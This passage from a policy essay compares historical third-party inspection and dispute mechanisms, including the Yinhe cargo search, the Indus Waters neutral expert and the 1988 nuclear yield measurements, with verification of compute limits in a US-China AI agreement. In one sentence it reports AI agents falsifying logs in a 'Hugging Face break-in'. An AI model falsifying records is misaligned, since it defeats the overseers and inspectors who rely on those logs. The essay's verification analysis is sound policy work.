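Accounts differ on who carried out the inspection. The State Department said that Saudi officials led it. The Chinese government described it as the work of Chinese and Saudi officials, "backed by American experts", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Tkacik remembered a larger American role, with about 23 people from the CIA going straight to the suspect container and finding toys and ballpoint pens. In his account, they then asked to see the other containers, and the port unloaded them all.

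The formal arrangement allowed China to say that it had not submitted a Chinese ship to an American search, while the Americans could still direct inspectors to the container they cared about. Each government could describe the event differently to its own public, which probably made it easier for Beijing to agree.

The inspectors had to establish only whether the ship carried either of the two named chemicals. Washington at first suspected one container, but the search grew to cover the whole cargo. On 2 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wu Jianmin announced that neither chemical was in the cargo loaded at a Chinese port, including goods from Hong Kong destined for Iran. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that it was unclear from his statement whether inspectors had opened all 600 containers. Two days later the State Department spokesman Mike McCurry confirmed a search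 of the 600 containers, which "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship".

Chinese accounts say that representatives of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States all signed the inspection report on 4 September. The American signature kept Washington from later disputing how the inspectors had worked. But the report covered only what was on the ship when the inspectors opened it, so the accusers could still hold their original belief.

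### What each side said afterwards

McCurry called the inconvenience to the ship and to the Saudi and Chinese governments "unfortunate". He thanked both governments for their help and said the original information had come from several credible sources, which he did not name. China called the United States a "self-styled world cop" and demanded a public apology and compensation for its financial losses, but received neither.

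Some American officials still believed privately that the ship had carried the chemicals when it left China and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. One senior official told the Los Angeles Times that it did not matter whether the chemicals had been aboard, because other countries would see that the United States was willing to act. The inspection settled what to do with the ship, which went on its way, but not whether the accusation had been true.

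Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to the United States, told the Stanford University News Service that the chemicals had been on the ship's original loading list, but that Chinese customs officers had refused to let them leave. He said Beijing learned of the planned shipment only when it intercepted an American agent's report to Washington. Hua had this from unnamed sources in China, and nobody has confirmed it. It would explain why the cargo did not match the manifest, though so would Tkacik's simplest guess, that the container missed the ship.

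Tkacik also took seriously the possibility that China had planted the information to embarrass American intelligence, but said he and his colleagues could never work out whether it was a trap or bad luck. Hua blamed Washington for not warning Beijing privately before the ship sailed. He was right that the Americans had waited on purpose, but China made the dispute public.

The failed accusation did lasting harm to the United States. Tkacik recalled that China cited the *Yinhe* whenever American officials later brought it intelligence about weapons sales, although he still thought China's record on such sales in the early 1990s was poor. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the embarrassment would make officials too cautious to act on good information. Both effects would matter under an AI agreement. If a government made one mistaken charge about a data centre, the other side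 might be less willing to answer the next one, even if it was correct.

The dispute over compensation arose partly because no one had decided before the search who would pay if it found nothing. An AI agreement could easily include such a rule, for instance by making the accuser pay for the computing time a data centre loses during an inspection. The payment would cover the cost without anyone admitting fault, which Washington might accept more easily than an apology.

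### The commission the two countries already had on paper

The United States and the Republic of China had agreed on a procedure for such disputes in a treaty signed on 15 September 1914. It was one of a series that William Jennings Bryan, the American Secretary of State, was signing, meant to give governments time to calm down before they went to war. *Secretary Bryan's Peace Plan*, a 1914 law journal article, noted that the treaties' provisions varied but their principle was the same. Governments would send disputes that diplomacy had failed to settle to a commission of inquiry, and would not begin hostilities until it had reported.

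Britain signed its treaty with Bryan on the same day as China, and the UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) has the typical terms:

- The commission has five members. Each government chooses one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and the two governments agree on the fifth, who may not be a citizen of either.
- The commission must finish its report within one year of starting work, unless the governments agree to change the limit.
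- After the report, each government is free to act as it thinks best.

The membership rule addresses the deadlock that equal seats can cause. Each government chooses the same number of members, but three of the five come from neither country, and five members can form a majority. The rule's weak point is that both governments must approve the fifth member, so they need to fill that seat before a dispute begins.

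Washington and Beijing were slow to organise their commission. The original deadline was 22 April 1916, about six months after the treaty took effect, but notes to the *Treaty between China and The United States for the Advancement of Peace* (1916) record that the governments extended it to 1 August. The Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* list similar US extensions with France, Britain, Italy and Spain.

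The commission seems never to have heard a dispute, and its sister commissions did little more. According to *Discovery Made in U.S. Archives*, a 1955 newspaper report, the one for the United States and Sweden had members and a chairman but had never met. It is also doubtful whether the treaty is still in force. The People's Republic, founded in 1949, did not sign it, and its government reserved the right to recognise, cancel or renegotiate its predecessors' treaties one by one.

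One of Bryan's treaties eventually produced a decision. In September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. The United States held Chile's secret police responsible. In January 1989 it invoked its 1914 treaty with Chile, as the later *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Chile* recounts. Chile did not admit responsibility, but in 1990, after its military government had left power, it agreed to pay the families a sum that the treaty's commission would set. The commission was to calculate the amount as if Chile were liable, without deciding whether it was. In January 1992 it set the amount at about $2.6 million, in a decision that the United Nations reprinted in *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (2006).

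An old procedure can therefore still help once both governments want a settlement, and an outsider may make more progress by setting a payment than by assigning blame. But Chile agreed to the inquiry only after a change of government, more than thirteen years after the killings. The United States and China did not use their own commission in 1993.

The two governments did not use third-country inspection in 2001 either, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island and the Chinese pilot died. They discussed the cause but held no joint inquiry, and each kept blaming the other's pilot.

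### How the two models meet the five-part test

| Question | The *Yinhe* search | A commission on Bryan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result bind? | No, but the ship went free | No |
| Who picks the outsider? | Both governments, during the quarrel, with Saudi consent | Each names two members, and both agree on the fifth |
| What secrets does the outsider see? | A merchant ship's cargo | Whatever the dispute involves |
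| Is the question technical? | Yes, whether two chemicals were aboard | Not necessarily, since the treaties covered political disputes too |
| May a party lawfully walk away? | China could have refused or ordered the ship home | Each must wait for the report, then may act freely |

The search passes most of the test, which helps to explain why both governments accepted it. It also avoided a problem the United States had complained of in the Nicaragua case, where the proof was intelligence it would not show to judges. The Saudis did not need to see American intelligence because they were examining the cargo. An accuser in the data-centre dispute could likewise name a building and a thirty-day period without explaining how it came to suspect them. The accusation would still reveal something, just as Washington showed Beijing roughly what its sources knew by naming two chemicals and one ship.

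Bryan's model has a better method for choosing the outsiders, but it is far too slow. A training run can finish in a month, and a government that believed the other was building a dangerous system would be unlikely to wait a year for a report. The *Yinhe* inspectors finished in about a week once the ship was in port.

### From cargo to computer logs

China had strong reasons to accept the search because the ship needed a port and the Gulf states controlled the ports. A data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia needs no foreign government's permission to keep running, so no third country has the same leverage over its owner. The closest parallel would be a Chinese company renting chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Malaysian government could admit inspectors to the building, much as the Saudis admitted them to the port, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to open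 a site at home.

Evidence of a training run would also be harder to examine than a ship's cargo. Cargo stays in its container unless someone moves it, but the chips used for a training run can be used to answer users' questions the next morning. The trained model may remain, but its operator can copy it elsewhere and delete the original. Inspectors would mostly depend on logs of what each chip did, written by the operator's own software.

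In 1993 the Yinhe's cargo did not match its manifest, and the inspectors relied on the cargo. Inspectors in the data-centre dispute would have little besides the operator's logs, which the operator could edit before anyone arrived. In the Hugging Face break-in, the AI agents themselves falsified logs. Some American officials still believed after the 1993 search that the ship had carried the chemicals, relying on the gap of several weeks between the suspected loading and the inspection. With computer records, a gap of an hour might be enough to raise the same doubt.

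One remedy is to make later changes to the logs detectable. Each day the operator could send an outside laboratory a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short string calculated from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. The operator would hand over the logs only if a dispute arose, and the laboratory would then check them against the hashes. This would not catch an operator whose software wrote false entries from the start. To test for that, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the recorded work on their own chips and compare the results, although they would need access to the model.

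If the logs are accurate, the data centre is in one respect easier to inspect than the *Yinhe*. The accusation about the *Yinhe* concerned a single container among 600, so inspectors who opened 60 at random would have missed it nine times out of ten, and they had to open them all. The data-centre dispute is about a proportion, which a small sample can estimate. The 2,000 chips ran for 720 hours each, or 1.44 million chip-hours in all. Suppose inspectors examine 100 of these chip-hours at random, and the chips did about the same amount of work in each. If the operating government is right, about 25 of the 100 will be training, and chance will rarely move that figure by more than nine either way. If the accuser is right, all 100 will be training. The limit corresponds to about 48 of the 100, so the sample would almost certainly show whether the run exceeded it.

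Secrecy would be the larger obstacle. Toys and pens revealed nothing about China's industry, and China lost mainly time and pride when the 600 containers were opened. The records of a training run would reveal far more, and a government might refuse to show them even if it had broken no rule. Inspectors who had already worked with both governments would be more likely to see such records than a team assembled during a crisis. The laboratory that stored the hashes would in any case have to start work before any dispute arose, so the two governments would need to appoint it in advance and keep it in place.

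## A neutral engineer as umpire: India, Pakistan and the Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan agreed in 1960, before either had nuclear weapons, to let a neutral engineer settle their technical disagreements over shared rivers. The Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered, divides six rivers between them. India gets the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan gets most of the water from the three western ones, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab. But the western rivers reach Pakistan through territory that India controls, and the treaty lets India build hydroelectric plants there if they store little water. Pakistan fears that India could use large reservoirs to hold back water when farmers need it. India argues that dams built under very tight storage limits would soon fill with silt.

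### From two commissioners to a court

Each government appoints one commissioner, ordinarily a senior engineer, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission. It is the smallest possible body with equal seats, and under Article IX of *The Indus Waters Treaty* it can settle a question only by agreement. But either commissioner can require the commission to inspect a dam promptly, without the other's agreement, and each may bring two advisers. The governments also share records of daily river measurements, normally once a month.

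When the commissioners disagree, the matter goes to outsiders by one of two routes:

- A neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer, decides technical questions. An annex lists twenty-three kinds, including whether the design of a power plant meets the treaty's criteria. Either commissioner can demand an expert without the other's consent.
- A court of arbitration with seven members decides the remaining disputes, which are mostly legal. The governments must first try to negotiate, but either can demand the court if it thinks the talks are failing or the other side is delaying them.

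The governments have one month to choose an expert together. If they fail, a person or body they agreed on beforehand chooses. If they agreed on nobody, the World Bank chooses after consulting both. For the court, each government names two arbitrators. If they cannot agree on the other three, they draw lots to decide who will pick them. The president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the head of Imperial College London, for example, might pick the engineer on the court.

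India and Pakistan consented to this procedure in 1960, so neither can stop an expert's appointment by rejecting every candidate. The expert's decision is final on the particular matter and binds any later court. The expert also decides whether a matter is on the technical list, and can refer matters that are not on it to the court as disputes. While the expert is dealing with a difference, neither government can take it to the court. But Article IX has no rule for when one government asks for an expert and the other asks for a court over the same dam, before an expert or court has started work.

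### Baglihar

For forty-five years neither country called on the neutral expert. Then in January 2005 Pakistan objected to Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab. According to ASIL Insights (2025), the dispute was the first use of the treaty's procedures outside the commission's own meetings. The World Bank consulted both governments and in May named Raymond Lafitte, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, as the expert.

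Lafitte met the two sides five times, visited the site and went to the Indian town of Roorkee to see a hydraulic model of the dam. To judge whether the dam needed gates, he compared it with about 13,000 others in a world register. He delivered his decision in Bern on 12 February 2007, a little over two years after Pakistan's request. The figures below come from the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) and a confidential cable from the US Embassy in New Delhi, *Both Sides Victorious in Baglihar Verdict, India Perhaps More So* (2007).

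| Feature | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flood (the largest flood the dam must pass safely) | 16,500 cubic metres a second | 14,900 | 16,500 |
| Spillway (the outlets for surplus water) | Gated, with five low outlets that also flush silt | No gates needed, and any gates should sit higher | India's design |
| Freeboard (the height of the dam above the water) | 4.5 metres | 0.84 metres | 3 metres |
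| Pondage (water stored for hours of peak demand) | 37.50 million cubic metres | 6.22 million | 32.56 million |
| Intakes to the turbines | As drawn | About 7 metres higher | 3 metres higher |

Lafitte's figure for pondage was only about a sixth of the way from India's to Pakistan's, because he accepted India's method, which starts from changes in electricity demand, over Pakistan's, which starts from changes in the river's flow. His figure was lower than India's only because he assumed a slightly different daily pattern of generation.

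Both governments claimed victory. Kashmir Life's *Baglihar* counted six determinations, three for each side. The Indian government said that the three changes to its design "all arise from calculations and not from basic principles", and it expected the plant to run at peak for about 49 hours a week, as planned. The Indian newspaper editor Manoj Joshi told American diplomats that an outsider's involvement had made the result palatable in Pakistan. The ruling also demanded little of India, which had offered to lower the freeboard before the case began and expected no difficulty in raising the intakes.

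The reasoning behind the figures caused trouble later. The treaty requires designs to follow "customary and accepted practice", and Lafitte had to decide whether that meant the practice of 1960, when the governments signed it, or of his own day. He chose the latter, which allowed India to clear silt through low outlets, a technique engineers did not have in 1960. He had to interpret the treaty to settle a question of fact. His decision bound the parties for one dam, but the same reasoning could apply to every other dam on the western rivers. G. Parthasarathy, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, told the Americans the next day that it had "set precedents" and that India could go ahead with its Kishenganga project. Dawn reported that Salman M. A. Salman, a World Bank lawyer, also thought the decision would probably influence later readings of the treaty.

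Pakistan took Kishenganga, a plant on a tributary of the Jhelum, to a court of arbitration, which sat from 2010 and gave its final award in December 2013, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources. The court let India divert water through the plant but ruled against drawing reservoirs down to flush out silt, except in an emergency. In March 2013, Pakistan's commissioner called the court's view on flushing conclusive for all future plants of the same type on the western rivers and said Pakistan did not regard Lafitte's interpretation as valid, according to hearing slides published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Each country now had a precedent in its favour, India's from an engineer and Pakistan's from a court, which probably strongly influenced what each asked for next.

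### Two forums for one dispute

The next quarrel was over the design of the Kishenganga plant itself and of Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. Pakistan began arbitration on 19 August 2016, and India asked for a neutral expert. India complained that Pakistan had requested an expert in 2015 and then changed its mind.

India's case rests on the order of the steps. The design of a power plant is on the technical list. On India's reading, set out in Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), a disagreement becomes a dispute for the court only if it falls outside the list or the expert sends it there. Pakistan can point to Article IX, which bars a case from the court only while an expert is dealing with the matter, and nobody had appointed an expert in August 2016. It also had a practical argument, that the same questions arise at every dam and one general ruling would be better than a series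 of expert decisions. Neither country's argument is frivolous, and under the treaty, no one had the job of choosing between them.

The World Bank had to act on both requests. In December 2016 it paused both processes, fearing that an expert and a court would contradict each other. IPRI's *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960* (2022), a brief from a Pakistani research institute, says the pause lasted almost six years and did "irreparable damage" to Pakistan. Like a tied vote, the pause left the existing situation in place. India was already building the Kishenganga plant, which it finished during the pause and opened in 2018.

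In October 2022 the Bank stopped waiting and let both proceedings go ahead. It named Michel Lino, a French engineer, as the expert. According to NatStrat's *Indus Waters Dispute*, he had become president of the International Commission on Large Dams, whose register Lafitte had used. The Bank also appointed Sean Murphy, an American law professor, to chair the court. India refused to name its two arbitrators, so the court has five members instead of seven, and Pakistan chose two of them.

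Each body then decided that it could hear the case. The court ruled in July 2023 that India's absence did not deprive it of authority, and India replied that the expert's was "the only valid proceeding at this juncture", according to SDPI's *Future of the Indus Waters Treaty*. In January 2025 Lino found that he had the authority to settle all the points of difference. He also rejected the idea that either body "ought to defer" to the other, ThePrint reported. No higher authority could stop the expert India wanted or the court Pakistan wanted.

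In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced that it was placing the treaty "in abeyance". The treaty has no exit clause and continues until both governments ratify another treaty ending it. India used abeyance to get around this requirement. Pakistan's foreign ministry later said that India had also stopped attending the expert's meetings, after defending that forum for eight years.

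The court continued its work, and in August 2025 it ruled that India's right to build on the western rivers is an exception to a general duty to let the water flow, and must therefore be read strictly. Lafitte, by contrast, had stressed making full use of the rivers. A further award, on 15 May 2026, dealt with pondage, the subject of Lafitte's most contested number. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) summarises the new rule, under which India must calculate pondage from a realistic forecast of how the plant will run, and may not inflate the forecast to justify more storage.

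India had not answered the invitation to an April 2026 hearing on whether the treaty was still in force (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026). On 31 August the court held unanimously that it was. The court reasoned that even if India's allegations about terrorism were true, they would not establish a material breach of an agreement about water (Daily Sabah, *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*). It also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after Lino's final decision. It refused several other measures Pakistan wanted (Free Press Journal, *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*, 2026). The Indian foreign ministry said the court's pronouncements "will have no effect" on its projects (Latif, *India remains bound by and must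 observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, 2026).

*Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that Lino should decide in July 2027, almost eleven years after Pakistan began its case. Probably no procedure could have withstood India's response to the Kashmir attack and the four days of fighting that followed in May 2025, but that does not explain the six years lost before the attack. The treaty had a procedure for almost every kind of deadlock except a disagreement about which procedure applied.

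### The eight-nation proposal of 1962

In the early 1960s, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union considered an umpire drawn from neutral countries. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted a right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies.

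On 16 April 1962, eight countries outside the two alliances offered a compromise at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed an international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, which would collect readings from observation posts around the world. If a reading looked suspicious, the government concerned would have to give the scientists the facts they needed, and it "could invite" them to visit the site. The commission would send its assessment to all the parties, and each would decide for itself what to do about the treaty.

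The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation within days. The United States accepted it as one of the bases, and soon resumed testing in the atmosphere. The replies sounded similar, but Moscow read "could invite" as leaving a government free not to invite anyone, while Washington insisted that a ban needed inspections that the suspected government could not refuse. The eight sponsors did not settle the point, and they had some reason not to, since the vagueness had let both sides accept the text.

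The governments then argued about how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year on its territory, and the United States came down to seven. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that let underground tests continue but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory.

Two features of the 1962 plan would suit Washington and Beijing better than the Indus design. The scientists would have reported facts and left the consequences to governments, and the commission would have existed before any suspicion arose. Its weakness was that the scientists, however neutral and skilled, would have had only a seismograph trace to judge unless the suspected country let them in.

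### A panel to recognise general intelligence

Two companies have also agreed to use independent experts, though on a question much less suited to expert judgment. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a contract under which some of their obligations changed once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI system that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI's board would have decided when that had happened, but in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration.

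OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. An early declaration would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. In their announcement, the companies did not say who the experts were, who would choose them or what test they would apply.

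In April 2026, before OpenAI had made any declaration for a panel to check, the companies changed the terms so that payments would run until 2030, up to a maximum amount, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. This removed the panel's main purpose, since no one had to judge whether a fixed date had been reached, and both companies could plan around it.

The episode is thin evidence about governments, since two firms can trade money for certainty, which is not an option for rivals worried about an attack. But it shows that an umpire is of little use when nobody has defined what to measure. An American proposal to have experts certify "super intelligence", the term in Washington's name for the talks with China, would have the same problem as the AGI panel. A limit measured in FLOP would avoid this problem, at least until someone disputed what to count.

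### An umpire for the data centre

Asking an umpire in the data-centre dispute whether more than 48 per cent of the operations went into training would raise the same problem as "customary and accepted practice", because the umpire would have to decide what counts as training. Fine-tuning is hard to classify, and reinforcement learning is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is computationally the same work as answering users, so it looks like inference.

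Whether practice attempts count as training could decide the case. The operating government claims that about 0.52 × 10^24 operations were training and about 1.56 × 10^24 were inference. If a third of that inference was practice attempts, and the agreement counted them as training, the training total would double to about 1.04 × 10^24 and exceed the limit. An umpire who counted them would be interpreting the agreement, and the losing government would say so, as Pakistan did of Lafitte.

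A safer question for the umpire is how many operations went to each of four uses: initial training, fine-tuning, practice attempts and answering users. The umpire would report four numbers, each with a margin of error, and would not use the word "violation". The numbers would settle the matter if the agreement's definition were clear; otherwise, the governments would at least be arguing only about the definition.

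A fixed order of steps would deal with the quarrel that stopped the Indus procedure. Every accusation about a data centre would go to the umpire first, and no other body could take it up until the measurements were finished or a deadline had passed. The accused side could still object that the case was legal or political, but the objection would have to wait while the umpire took measurements.

#### Who has the skill

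Lafitte could draw on a century of published dam engineering. Large training runs have no comparable public record, and the people who know most about them work for American and Chinese companies. A third-country laboratory would need staff who had run large training jobs on both Nvidia chips and Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

Switzerland is a strong candidate. In 2025 Lafitte's old university, its sister institute in Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an openly published language model. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that is

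6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations,

about six times the limit in the data-centre dispute. The Swiss therefore know at first hand what such a run looks like. Switzerland also hosted the 2024 talks on AI and has a free-trade agreement with China. Unfortunately, an agreement that applied the limit everywhere would forbid the Swiss to do it again, and their experience would go out of date.

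Singapore has a government-backed AI safety institute and good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and in 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to write a list of shared research priorities. Washington might object that banned chips have reached China through Singapore's traders. Britain's AI Security Institute probably has more experience of testing advanced models than any other body outside the two countries. But Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, and Beijing, which distrusted a Japanese judge, is unlikely to trust a British laboratory. It is also unlikely to trust institutes in Japan, Canada and South Korea.

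Nationality would cause problems inside the laboratories as well. Many AI researchers in Zurich or Singapore are Chinese or American citizens, and others may hope to work for a company they are examining. The rules could bar nationals of both countries from the umpire's team and make its members promise not to take such jobs for some years. Both rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so it would be wise to start training more of them well before the agreement took effect.

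#### What the umpire must see

Training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results, so traffic between them is heavy and regular. Chips running inference work in small groups and exchange little data. An umpire could therefore use traffic and power records to distinguish most training from most inference without reading the model or its data.

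They would not identify practice attempts. To do that, the umpire would need to trace whether the model's outputs went to customers or back into training, and use the model itself to rerun a sample of the work. This would be safest inside the data centre, on machines that never leave the building, with the umpire taking away only the four numbers. The operator would still have to let foreigners near its most valuable property. Disputes over dams are far easier to umpire, since Lafitte could argue about gates and intakes openly with both governments present.

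The umpire would also need the evidence to be intact when it arrived. The court's order on concrete at Ratle suggests a modest interim rule, forbidding only the steps that would make a later finding useless. On the day of an accusation, the operator would have to store a sealed copy of the model and its logs on site, and could not use the disputed model to train others until the umpire reported. The rest of the data centre could keep working. India has ignored the Ratle order, or at least says it will, so such a rule would be most useful where sensors or the umpire's seals would reveal a breach.

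#### Who appoints

The World Bank would be a poor choice for this role. Its president has always been an American citizen, so China would not consider it neutral. More important, the Bank had discretion and used it to wait for six years. Any appointing authority that a great power can pressure may do the same.

The two governments could choose an umpire without needing an outside body to appoint one. When they signed the agreement, neither would know which of them would be accused first, so they could agree on a list of nine laboratories. In a dispute, they would take turns striking out one name at a time, four each, and the last laboratory left would be the umpire. A government that didn't strike out a name in time, say within 24 hours, would lose that turn, and the other would continue. An accused government that refused to take part would therefore leave the choice to its accuser. India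 lost its say in a similar way when it named no arbitrators, though that evidently wasn't enough to bring it back.

The list of laboratories is the weak point, because a government could refuse to replace those that closed or withdrew, leaving fewer to choose from over time. An agreement could reduce this danger by keeping each laboratory on the list until both governments approved a successor, and by paying the laboratories a yearly fee to encourage them to stay.

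#### Whether the finding should bind

Lafitte's decision bound both governments, and India, which had to give up little, complied. The court's awards also bind both, but India disregards them. The legal force of a ruling therefore seems to matter less than how much the loser must give up and whether it took part in the proceedings. Washington and Beijing have both rejected binding rulings where they claimed that security was at stake, so it would be sensible to make only the numbers binding. Neither could dispute in the joint body that 1.04 × 10^24 operations had gone to training, but each would decide for itself how to respond, as in the plan of 1962.

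A government caught over the limit could still use its vote to block any penalty, but it could no longer deny the breach. The accuser could show the umpire's numbers to allies or cite them as its reason for leaving the agreement. Some will think this too weak for a technology they regard as dangerous. A stronger rule would have the finding itself trigger a shutdown, but that would give an outside laboratory control over a great power's data centres, and neither government has accepted anything close to that.

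The Indus treaty does not let either side withdraw on its own, but India still put it in abeyance. An agreement that allowed withdrawal on six months' notice would only need to keep the parties in place for the few weeks an umpire takes to measure, not through a crisis on that scale.

Some American and Chinese officials would object even to binding numbers, because only the umpire would have seen the logs and the model. If the umpire made a mistake, the losing government would have to accept a figure that its own experts could not check.

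## Joint fact-finding: the 1988 nuclear test measurements and the 2021 COVID-19 origins study

On a joint fact-finding panel, experts from both governments see the evidence and do the measuring, so neither side has to trust a figure it cannot check. Each side names half the members, so neither has a majority, and the panel helps only if the evidence persuades both halves. American and Soviet scientists managed this in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions together. Chinese and international scientists studied the origin of COVID-19 together in 2021, but the dispute continued.

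### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were observing the limit.

The United States had no instruments near the Soviet test sites, so it estimated yields from seismic waves, the vibrations that an explosion sends through the Earth, recorded at stations thousands of kilometres away. In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration complained in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused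 the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. They think the accusations rested on a known error in reading the seismic records. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete ban on testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists first work out an explosion's magnitude, m. They take the height of the earliest waves to arrive, known as P waves, divide it by the time one wave lasts, take the logarithm, correct for distance and average the results from many stations. They then find the yield, Y, in kilotons, from the relation

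m = a + b log Y.

The logarithm is to base 10, and a and b are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known yield. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Because b is less than 1, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield.

American analysts had fitted their constants to tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under both places is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies over colder rock that absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal.

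The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) includes constants for both sites:

- Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y

Take a Soviet test exactly at the legal limit. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.176, so the magnitude is

4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176 ≈ 6.126.

An analyst who reads that magnitude with the Nevada relation gets

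log Y = (6.126 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 2.623, so Y ≈ 420 kilotons.

The legal 150-kiloton test appears to be about 420 kilotons, or 2.8 times its real size. Another published pair of constants gives about 470 kilotons, or 3.1 times. Neither figure is precise, since the first pair comes from explosions below 150 kilotons and 420 is far outside that range. But the United States had seen an error of this size on its own territory. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion it set off in Alaska in 1965.

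Analysts can correct for this by subtracting a "bias correction" from the magnitude before converting it to a yield. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted that Soviet tests needed one. They recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they were more worried about missing a violation than about wrongly reporting one. With the constants above, the two relations differ by 0.38 of a magnitude unit at 150 kilotons. If analysts correct for half of that, a legal 150-kiloton test still looks like a test of about 250 kilotons.

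Random error was a separate problem, and officials often confused the two. In the 1970s American analysts put the uncertainty of their seismic estimates at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion would have less than one chance in forty of being estimated at 150 or below, and the same chance of being estimated above 600, so a government could not count on random error to hide a test that large.

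Seismologists can reduce random error by combining independent measurements. If they use three kinds of seismic wave, each uncertain by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty falls to a factor of about 1.5. Combining measurements does not reduce the Nevada error, because it shifts every reading in the same direction. To remove that error, seismologists needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The neutral scientists whom eight countries proposed in 1962 would also have needed them.

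The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only once both sides had ratified it. The United States had not ratified it, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough without the data.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, reviewed the accusations in 1988 and found that all the estimates of Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was obeying the limit. With a lower bias correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts used the same method.

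### One explosion at each site

President Reagan wanted a different instrument, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The method can be accurate, but at yields near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons. Soviet scientists trusted their seismographs, and each government doubted the instrument the other preferred.

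The two governments agreed at the Washington summit in December 1987 to try out the methods together, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the agreement provided for two nuclear explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides measuring the yield of each on site. The Soviet Union also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests.

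The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test was "in conformity" with the limit. If the yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX was within its claimed accuracy of about 30 per cent, but so was the seismic method it was supposed to replace. These figures come from the press because the governments did not publish the results.

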